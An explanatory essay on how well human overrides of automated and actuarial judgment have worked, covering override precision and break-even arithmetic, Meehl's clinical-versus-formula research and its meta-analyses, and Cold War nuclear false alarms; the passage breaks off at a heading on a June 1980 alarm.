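# The Track Record of Human Overrides of Automated and Actuarial Judgment

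## What an override is and how to judge whether it helped

In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, correctly judged that a computer warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Bail judges in a large American city often overrode a score that predicts whether a defendant will skip court or face a new arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that nine in ten of these judges did worse than the score when they overrode it.

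An override is a person's decision to act against the verdict, recommendation or action of an automated system or formula. The system can be anything from a points table on paper to an AI model. Research on overrides goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published a comparison of clinicians with statistical formulas, and now covers missile warning, aviation, nuclear power, chess, the courts and medicine. In the terms of Meehl's field, actuarial judgment is a conclusion reached by applying a fixed rule or formula to recorded data, while clinical judgment is a conclusion a person reaches by weighing the evidence mentally. Clinical judgment includes the conclusions of judges and engineers as well as doctors.

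A case override rejects one verdict or action while the system keeps running. For example, a judge releases a defendant scored as high-risk, and the next defendant still arrives with a score. A system halt is a decision to stop, withdraw or suspend the whole system. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the two for systems it classes as high-risk. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one clause covers a person's power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and the next covers a stop button that brings the system to a safe halt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, groups stopping, overriding and modifying together as forms of intervention, but halts and overrides need to be assessed separately. A halt gives up all the system's correct verdicts along with its errors, so its value depends mostly on what replaces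 the system. A case override affects only one verdict, and anyone who later learns the truth can check whether it was right.

### The fourfold table

Take a system that gives one of two verdicts, such as release or detain. The system is right or wrong, and the person accepts the verdict or overrules it. That makes four outcomes, for which Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use these names:

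| | Person accepts | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| **System wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls the two bad cells over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it.

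You can learn almost nothing about whether overrides helped from how often they happen. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through a case in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. At that same override rate, the final decisions are 100% correct if people override only the AI's errors and 33.3% correct if they override only its correct verdicts.

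### Precision and the break-even ratio

The more useful number is override precision, written *p*: the share of all overrides in which the person was right and the system wrong. Let *H* be the harm of letting a system error stand and *C* the cost of overturning a correct verdict. An average override then prevents *p* × *H* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. A right to override pays when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

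The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, or how many times worse a missed error must be than a wrongly overturned verdict before overriding is worthwhile. The ratio is 1 at a precision of 50%, 4 at 20%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%.

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic to decide when a test result justifies treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* applies the same formula to deciding which heart patients should go straight to a catheter examination.

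Now suppose that a system decides 10,000 cases and errs in 200 of them. People overrule it 500 times and are right in 60.

| | Person accepts | Person overrules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 9,360 | 440 | 9,800 |
| **System wrong** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The 60 corrective overrides reduce the system's errors from 200 to 140. The other 440 overrides turn correct verdicts into errors, which raises the total to 580 and lowers accuracy from 98.0% to 94.2%. Precision is 60 / 500, or 12%, and the break-even ratio is 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.3.

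Whether these people did more harm than good depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a missed error does 10 units of harm and a wrongly overturned verdict does 1, the system alone produces 2,000 units of harm and the system with overrides produces 1,840 (140 × 10, plus 440). The overrides reduce total harm even though they nearly triple the number of errors. If a missed error does only 5 units of harm, the totals are 1,000 and 1,140, so the overrides increase total harm.

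The people in this example had some skill at spotting errors. They overruled 30% of the wrong verdicts and only 4.5% of the right ones, and they caught six times as many errors as they would have by picking 500 cases at random. Their overrides still did more harm than good because errors were rare. They corrected 60 wrong verdicts, but overruling 4.5% of the 9,800 right ones created about 440 new errors. If the same people, with the same ability to tell good verdicts from bad, reviewed a worse system that erred in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, they would overrule 600 wrong verdicts and about 360 right ones. Precision would rise to about 63%, and errors would fall from 2,000 to roughly 1,760. A person's record of useful overrides against a poor system is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would do against a good one.

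Precision is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the 140 errors that people let through. Someone who overrules once in a career and is right has a precision of 100% but helps hardly at all. Precision also averages together overrides made on stronger and weaker grounds. The 500 overrides might include 100 in which the person had solid information and was right 50 times, and 400 hunches that were right 10 times. The break-even ratio is 1 for the solid cases and 39 for the hunches. A rule that permitted only the solid cases would keep 50 of the 60 correct overrides and cut the wrong ones from 440 to 50. The formula also assumes only two possible verdicts. A doctor who rightly rejects a computer's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which makes the correction worth less than *H*.

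The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues provides real numbers for all four cells. They showed 240 people listings from a German website, along with advice from the AI model GPT-5.1, and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was correct exactly 75% of the time. Participants overruled it in 30.5% of trials. Of those 30.5 percentage points, 9.7 were corrections of bad advice and 20.8 were reversals of good advice, which gives a precision of about 32% and a break-even ratio of about 2.1. Participants' final decisions were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. Overruling at random would have had a precision of 25%, so participants were only somewhat better than chance at choosing when to overrule. The researchers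 had excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have done better, and a different error rate in the advice would have produced a different precision.

In the same experiment, final accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of participants' judgment. Some participants saw only the model's advice. Others also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately, with written reasons. The second group was more accurate, at 66.9% against 61.8%, but it overruled a smaller share of the bad advice, 35.4% against 43.8%. Its accuracy was higher because it agreed with the model more often, whether the advice was good or bad, and the model was usually right.

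### Disagreement about goals

Judging an override this way requires agreement on what counts as a correct decision. A judge may overrule a score because she thinks it misstates the defendant's risk, or because she wants to detain more people than the score's designers did. Angelova and colleagues separate these motives by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare misconduct among her 80 with the misconduct expected among the 80 the score ranks safest. A judge who differs from the designers only in strictness will match the score on this test, so any gap must come from her ranking the defendants differently.

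She might do that because she weighs the recorded facts differently, or because she has private information, meaning something she knows about the case that the system did not receive. Private information is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge, but it can also be noise. Angelova and colleagues use the term for both the aggravating factors that a pretrial officer writes on a report and whether the local football team won that week.

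### Outcomes nobody sees

Filling in the fourfold table requires knowing whether the system was right, and an override often prevents anyone from finding out. A judge who detains a defendant despite a low risk score never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a name that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It arises wherever a decision screens people in or out. An employer, for example, does not see how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

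The gap in the evidence is rarely equal for lenient and harsh overrides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 948 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge had a formula's recommendation. The judge went against it 232 times. In 162 of those cases the formula recommended cash bail and the judge required none, so the records show how the defendant behaved under the more lenient decision. In the other 70 the judge required cash bail where the formula did not, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done without it. A count of visible mistakes will therefore include cases where the judge was too lenient but miss most of those where she was too harsh.

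Angelova and colleagues tested how much the missing outcomes could matter by making the two most extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have misbehaved. Under these assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. Their estimate of nine in ten relies on the court having assigned cases to judges nearly at random. Lenient judges release the kind of defendant whom strict judges detain, so outcomes in the lenient judges' cases help to estimate how the defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. The method is reasonable, but it involves extrapolation, so the result is an estimate and not a count.

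Private information is the best reason to overrule a system, but it also makes an override hardest to evaluate. If the records contain everything that influenced a judge's decision, analysts can often correct for missing outcomes by matching detained defendants with similar released ones. This matching fails when the judge acted on something outside the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this situation and, without stronger assumptions, can offer only a range of possible answers.

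### What people remember

People hear more about overrides that corrected a machine's error than about harmful overrides or the times the machine was right. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* describes Petrov's decision as a sample of one and notes that the public knows when nuclear warning systems failed but not how often they worked well. In the 10,000-case example, each of the 60 corrective overrides could make a story about a person who caught a machine's mistake. The 440 detrimental ones look like ordinary decisions that turned out badly, if anyone notices them at all. Someone who had heard only the stories would conclude that people should overrule the system more often.

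Accident files are biased in the opposite direction. Investigators open them after a crash or a meltdown, so the files include operators who switched off a working safety system but seldom those who switched off a faulty one in time. Neither collection can be used to calculate the precision of overrides, because neither includes all of them.

Even a well-documented success may owe something to luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of grading a person's reliance on AI. Outcome grading depends on whether the AI turned out to be correct in that case. Strategy grading depends on whether the person could have expected to do better than the AI, given what was known at the time. A driver who ignores the satnav on a whim and happens to avoid a traffic jam has a good outcome despite a poor strategy. Strategy is the fairer standard for a single famous case, so it matters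 a great deal what the overruling person knew. Over thousands of cases, luck tends to even out, and precision becomes a fair guide to the strategy.

### Person alone, machine alone, and both together

Many studies compare how accurately people and formulas judge the same cases, but they don't measure overrides, because a person who is less accurate than a system overall can still improve its results. Suppose the system gets 98% of 10,000 cases right and a person working alone would get 90%. If she overrules the system in only 100 cases, where she has good private information, and is right in 80 of them, errors fall from 200 to 140. A person who is more accurate than the system on average can also make its results worse by overruling it in the wrong cases.

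People also decide differently once they have seen the machine's recommendation. The Dane County judge heard another 943 cases without the recommendation, and the decisions differed from what the formula would have advised in about 30% of them. When the judge saw the recommendation, the decisions differed from it in about 24.5% of cases. Only the 24.5% is an override rate, because in the other cases the judge had no recommendation to override.

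Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, because a person who agrees with the machine may have deferred to it or may have already held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a method that records the person's first judgment, shows the AI's advice, and then records the final decision. This method can measure reliance only when the first judgment differs from the advice. In those cases, it shows whether the person changed her judgment and whether the change helped.

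Judging whether a right to override helps requires comparing a system that a person may overrule with the same system when nobody may. Few institutions have ever run a system without that right.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

An anecdote can prove that a useful override is possible, and a good one records what the person knew that the system did not. An accident report can better explain why someone overruled a working system or trusted a faulty one, because investigators reconstruct which instruments the operators could see, what they believed and how long they had. Neither kind of source can show how often these things happen.

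Estimating frequencies requires archives such as court files, hospital records, and logs of dismissed alerts. An archive study can count every override and, where outcomes are visible, calculate the precision. Its weakness is that some cells have missing outcomes, so the first thing to check is what the researchers assumed about them.

Randomised trials remove some of that guesswork. In Dane County, chance determined whether the judge saw the formula's recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this design gives the exact difference in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with advice, apart from sampling error, even though neither rate can be known by itself. Each rate depends on the unknown share of defendants who would have behaved well if released without cash bail. Because the groups were formed by chance, that share is the same in both on average, and it cancels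 out when one rate is subtracted from the other. The trial had no arm in which the formula decided alone, so for that case the data give only upper and lower limits. A trial of this kind can therefore show whether advice helps a judge who is free to ignore it. It also narrows the answer to whether the judge should have that freedom, but doesn't always settle it.

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by planting errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) discusses exercises in which an organisation deliberately alters an AI's advice to see whether staff notice. Researchers know the correct answers in advance, so they can fill in every cell of the table. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and a drill in which a quarter of the advice is wrong cannot reproduce the boredom of monitoring a system that almost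 never fails.

Rare errors are the hardest case for all of these methods except the first two. If a system errs once in 100,000 verdicts, a trial of 2,000 cases will almost certainly contain no errors, in which case every override will be a mistake. Such a trial would measure the harm overrides do in normal operation, but not the harm they might prevent when the system errs. For missile warnings and reactor accidents, the remaining evidence is anecdotes, accident reports and whatever logs the operators kept.

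## Clinicians against formulas, from Meehl in 1954 to the meta-analyses

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that opened this field, Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula, given the facts about a patient, student or prisoner, better forecasts what that person will do. He gathered the studies in which both had judged the same cases. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he counted 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported that the exception had inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie.

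Meehl drew a cautious conclusion in 1954. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in school or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He knew little about the clinicians' skill, and complained that a Bavarian physician, about whom he was told nothing else, was hardly a fair sample of clinical judgment. Only five of the studies scored the clinicians separately, so averaging could have hidden a few very good ones in the rest.

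### Two early comparisons

The oldest study, published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, covered men paroled from three Illinois prisons. Burgess took 21 facts from each man's file, such as type of crime, sentence length and age, and counted how many favoured success. Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

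Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. By Meehl's figures, they were slightly more accurate than the count when they predicted success (85% and 80% right, against 76%) and much less accurate when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). Recht reports that the count was right 86% of the time for success and 51% for failure, perhaps because he uses a different cut-off. By his figures, the count matched or beat both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists had the advantage that they could call a man doubtful and make no prediction, while the count classified everyone.

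The second study had a much wider gap. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl give these results, which they read off Wittman's graph:

| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
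| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The design probably favoured the psychiatrists, since a staff meeting also judged each patient's outcome and may have been influenced by the earlier forecasts. Wittman set the scale's weights by judgment, using earlier studies, and nobody had tuned them to these patients.

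Many of the scale's items were clinical impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense, so psychiatrists still had to observe the patients. The scale replaced them only in combining the observations into a forecast, which was the step Meehl cared about. In another example from his book, skilled readers of case interviews rated clients on several specific factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with later progress in a new group of 47 clients (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance.

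### Why a simple formula is more accurate

One reason formulas do better is that they always give the same answer for the same file. A clinician who sees the same file on two different days may reach different conclusions because of tiredness, boredom or the case that came before it. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only lower accuracy.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, measured the cost of inconsistency. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge 861 patients from their profiles on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rate how likely each was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, using the 11 questionnaire scores. The equation was built to imitate the psychologist and contained no information about the true diagnoses. He then compared psychologists and equations with the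 actual diagnoses:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation imitating a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate imitation | 0.43 |
| Simple formula adding three scores and subtracting two | 0.44 |

The imitation was typically a little better than the person it imitated. Goldberg explains this with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

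accuracy of judge = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the judge's own equation agrees with that best one. *R*ₛ is how closely the judge follows his own equation. *C* is how well the part of his judgment that no linear equation captures predicts the part of the diagnosis that the best equation misses. The accuracy of the imitation is *G* × *R*ₑ.

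For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The imitation's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist applied his own equation inconsistently, which lowered his accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.24. His other insights added back about 0.05. So these psychologists picked up some real information when they departed from their own rules, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained.

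The result for averaged ratings supports this explanation. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while an equation imitating that mean had a correlation of only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random variation, so the equation could not improve on the mean. Grove and Meehl call Goldberg's effect small but robust, and count 15 studies that replicated it.

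Another reason formulas do better is that they can weight each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome in the past, which people find hard to do in their heads. But the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that equal weights, or even random ones, do surprisingly well as long as each fact counts in the right direction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes calls a model "proper" if its weights are the best available for predicting the outcome and "improper" otherwise.

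A small calculation shows why. Suppose two facts correlate at 0.3 and one should count twice as much as the other. A score that weights them equally will still correlate at 0.97 with the ideal score, so the two scores rank people in almost the same order. Most of the benefit comes from choosing relevant facts and adding them up the same way each time. Fitted weights still help somewhat, and Grove and Meehl found they gave the best results overall.

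Formulas also leave out facts that are vivid but don't predict much. In 1939 counsellors at the University of Minnesota forecast the first-term grades of 162 new students, using test scores, an eight-page personal record, an interviewer's notes and their own interview with each student. Theodore Sarbin compared their forecasts with those of a clerk who put only each student's high school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. For women the two methods predicted grades equally well, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.70. For men the correlation was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl saw no significant difference between the methods in 1954, but he and Grove later called the gap for men significant. The counsellors' additional information produced no visible improvement for either group.

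### The broken leg

Meehl saw that a formula will sometimes miss a decisive fact. In Grove and Meehl's version of his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. She should obviously ignore the equation. The literature has since used "broken-leg case" to mean one in which a person sees a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not contain.

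Such facts may each be rare, but there are so many different ones that together they could affect a sizeable share of cases. Grove and Meehl accept this, but they use arithmetic to challenge the assumption that clinicians can recognise these cases reliably.

Take a set of yes-or-no predictions made by both a clinician and a formula. Where the two agree, they are right equally often. Any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If *d* is the share of cases in which they disagree and *p* is the share of those disagreements in which the clinician is right, then

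clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = *d* × (2*p* − 1).

If clinicians were right in most of their disagreements with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall. In the studies, they usually aren't more accurate, and Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be wrong.

The arithmetic is sound, but it covers every disagreement, not only the broken legs. As Grove and Meehl point out, a clinician may disagree with a formula without having noticed anything special. She may have weighted the same facts badly, or differently from last week. She could be right in most of her real broken-leg cases, but the other disagreements would hide this. Telling her to stop making exceptions might then make her less accurate, because it would remove the good disagreements and leave the careless ones. The better policy would be to follow the formula by default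 and depart from it only for a clear broken leg. Grove and Meehl called this a very important question and knew of no study that had addressed it. Researchers have since counted overrides of risk scores in courts, but have seldom sorted them by reason.

The arithmetic also weights all errors equally, so its threshold for a useful departure from the formula is too high when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

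### When clinicians could see the formula's answer

In most of these studies the clinicians never saw the formula's prediction, so they could not override it. A few researchers did show it to them, and those studies are the closest this literature comes to a test of overrides.

Meehl's 1954 book includes a study in which Melton asked 14 counsellors to predict the first-year grades of 543 college students. Each counsellor had just interviewed the student for 45 minutes to an hour, and had the two numbers used in the formula plus several other test results. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were not significantly better. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the statistical evidence for this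 was borderline. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who became as accurate as the good ones.

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer reviewed a larger set of comparisons. In some the person had extra information, such as an interview, and in some the person could use the formula's own prediction. The formulas still did better in both situations.

In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A formula identified 83% of new cases correctly. Without the formula, experienced clinicians identified 58% and inexperienced ones 63%. When they were given the formula's answer, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced group to 68%, so both would still have done better by copying it.

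If each diagnosis was a simple yes or no, these figures limit how good the overrides can have been. The formula was wrong in 17 of 100 cases. The experienced clinicians made eight more errors than the formula, so they must have made eight more harmful overrides than useful ones. Even if they had corrected all 17 of the formula's errors, they would also have overturned 25 correct answers. At most about 40% of their overrides were right, and the share was probably lower.

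Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. They thought clinicians who made fewer exceptions might beat the formula, but said nobody had properly tested this. The evidence up to that point suggests that people are more accurate when they are shown a formula, but that letting them amend it makes the formula less accurate. This evidence comes from a few studies, mostly on students and psychiatric or neurological patients.

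### Why people see too many broken legs

Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows that it keeps people at home. Grove and Meehl argue that the exceptions clinicians find in practice are rarely as easy to observe or as predictable in their effects. A parole board may believe that a prisoner has had a change of heart, but it can't be sure that he has, and nobody knows how strongly such a change predicts good behaviour.

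These two doubts compound each other. Suppose a colleague thinks Professor X looked ill at lunch, and that illness would lower his chance of going to the cinema from 84% to 40%. If the colleague is certainly right, the best prediction is that the professor will stay at home. But if there is a 30% chance that the colleague misread him, the probability that he goes is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 84%, or about 53%. The formula's prediction that he will go should then stand, even though the colleague has noticed something relevant and is probably right about it.

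Almost anyone looks unusual if you examine them closely enough, because even ten yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in 1,024 ways. A clinician who treats unusual features as a reason to override the formula will have a reason in nearly every case.

The habit is hard to correct because clinicians remember the cases in which they could have corrected the formula's mistake, and forget that overriding it as readily in other cases would have caused mistakes. Many also never learn how their cases turned out. Feedback might help, but the results so far are mixed. Grove and Meehl cite an experiment in which Goldberg told judges after each of 861 cases whether they had been right. The judges were still far less accurate than a simple equation with equal weights.

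### The meta-analyses

By the 1990s there were enough studies to combine statistically. Grove and Meehl summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failure. The full version, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%.

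In the version that Grove and Meehl describe, the formula did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the two roughly tied in the other 64. Grove and Meehl found nothing that the eight had in common, which was disappointing because the project had aimed partly to find areas where clinicians do better. They attribute the eight to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. Experience and professional training made little difference. Within the published ranges, 64 wins for formulas and eight for clinicians out of 136 studies are the figures most favourable to formulas, so the frequent claim that clinicians win only about 5% of the time is the most one-sided reading of the data.

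In a tied study, the disagreement equation gives a *p* of about one half, meaning that the clinician is right in about half of the disagreements. That clinician evidently knows something useful, because someone who disagreed at random with a formula that is right 75% of the time would be right only a quarter of the time. But a study can count as tied despite a fairly large gap in accuracy. Grove and Meehl counted a study as tied unless the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct, while Recht puts the threshold at about five percentage points.

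Grove and Meehl argue that a tie in accuracy should favour the formula because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, which found that formulas predicted modestly better than mental health practitioners. Recht reports that among 48 of the comparisons, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. The formulas' advantage is less clear in some areas of medical diagnosis, where the few direct comparisons rarely show rules beating doctors. The two often differ mainly in how much risk of missing a disease each allows.

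### Were the comparisons fair?

Most of these studies gave clinicians the information they normally use, although clinicians have often objected that they were deprived of it. Grove and Meehl report that clinicians usually had everything the formula had and more, and that no study in their collection gave the formula more than the clinician. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. The objection is partly valid for experiments like Goldberg's, in which psychologists diagnosed patients they had never met from a page of scores.

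Researchers may also have picked tasks that suited formulas, though Meehl did roughly the opposite with the MMPI. He chose it because psychologists believed that reading a profile meant recognising complex patterns, which a sum of separate scores should miss. The range of subjects has also widened greatly since 1954 to include football results, types of jaundice and survival in pilot training. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes ten areas in which statistical prediction was superior.

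The meta-analysis did filter the evidence in other ways. Grove and Meehl left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict, because clinicians might have skipped the hardest cases. That is reasonable for comparing accuracy on the same cases, but this design doesn't measure whether clinicians know when to defer, which is a large part of using overrides well. They also required outcomes that researchers could score, which excludes plenty of clinicians' work.

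Some clinicians accept the results for the average practitioner but not for themselves. In Goldberg's data, the most accurate of the 29 psychologists was less accurate than the simple formula, and the best performer changed from one sample of patients to the next. Meehl had warned in 1954 that the top scorer in a group might have been lucky. A clinician can show that she is an exception only by keeping a record of her own predictions, which few do.

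### Is the result true by definition?

Recht accepts the evidence but thinks the result was close to inevitable. Meehl's question involves a small number of possible outcomes, data that can be made machine-readable, and a score based on average success. Under these conditions, Recht argues, a statistical rule will win "almost by definition".

His proof sorts people into groups whose recorded data are identical. Suppose 100 prisoners have the same record and 70 of them will succeed on parole. The best yes-or-no rule predicts success for all 100 and is right 70 times. A clinician who picks ten at random and predicts that they will fail can expect to be right about 63 of the other 90 and three of the ten, or 66 in total. To beat the rule, she must pick ten of whom more than five will fail, and the recorded data can't help her choose them. The same holds for any scoring method that averages over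 cases, because the best prediction for a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in it and how the scoring treats different errors.

The proof applies to the best possible rule for a given set of data, but a real formula may be badly made or out of date. Recht notes that formulas lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades without revision. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians' experience also goes out of date, and that a formula is easier to check and update. Those are fair points, but they don't guarantee that the formula a clinician has today predicts better than she does. Showing that takes evidence about that particular formula, and the comparative studies are good evidence mainly for formulas and populations like those they tested.

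The proof also doesn't cover facts outside the recorded data, such as the broken leg. Meehl addressed these at the end of the 1954 book, in a passage Recht quotes, where he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician says that a case is different, he argued, someone should count how often she has been right when she has said so before, and ignore her if her record is still worse than the formula's.

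This is a good rule when there are enough cases to count. It takes about 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish a clinician who is right in 60% of her overrides from one who is right in 50%. A busy parole board or hospital could collect that many, but someone watching for an event that may happen once in a career never will. There are also no past cases of such an event from which to estimate how often the formula is wrong. A rule that is right 99.99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining error is a catastrophe, and an average can hide this unless the scoring gives that error an enormous weight. For such rare events, Meehl's studies give good reason to distrust a feeling that this time is different, but they can't show that the feeling is wrong.

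## Nuclear false alarms, 1960–1995

Nuclear missile attack is the standard example of a danger too rare to provide a record of past cases. American and Soviet warning systems reported attacks many times during the Cold War, all falsely. Each time, people rejected the warning or held back until it proved false. Those who argue that a person should have the final say over a machine now usually cite five of these alarms. The case of Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962, does not belong with them because he overruled fellow officers, not a machine.

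### The moon over Norway, 5 October 1960

In 1960 a new US radar at Thule, Greenland, built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, mistook the moon rising over Norway for an attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that on 5 October the radar reported a massive attack to NORAD, the North American air defence command, with 99.9% certainty. The report put NORAD on its maximum alert level, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

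*That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, gives the usual account of how NORAD came to doubt the radar. Roy Slemon, NORAD's deputy commander, asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was, learned that he was at the United Nations in New York, and reasoned that the Soviets would not bomb their own leader. If the story is true, Slemon had something close to Meehl's broken leg, an easily checked fact that the radar could not take into account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a more sober collection of declassified documents with commentary, mentions only that people quickly understood the report to be false.

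### A simulated attack on live screens, 9 November 1979

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and a backup command post in Maryland showed a huge Soviet strike on American nuclear forces and their commanders, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but none that matched an all-out attack so well. The warning appeared at several command centres at once, so it did not look like a local glitch.

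Senior officers held an emergency conference call, and the underground crews who controlled the Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

The attack shown on the screens came from test software. NORAD was running a simulated Soviet strike on the computer system that also handled live warnings, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD (1980) reported on four months of tests and analysis, but its commander still could not say whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. It had a separate test site by 1981, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office.

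NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. The satellites and radars themselves showed no launches.

The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may be about a later one. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive follows Gates in dating the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits Kimball's date, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To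 a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that officials told reporters in November that the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders, which may have been true if Kimball is right.

### The faulty chip, 3 and 6 June 1980

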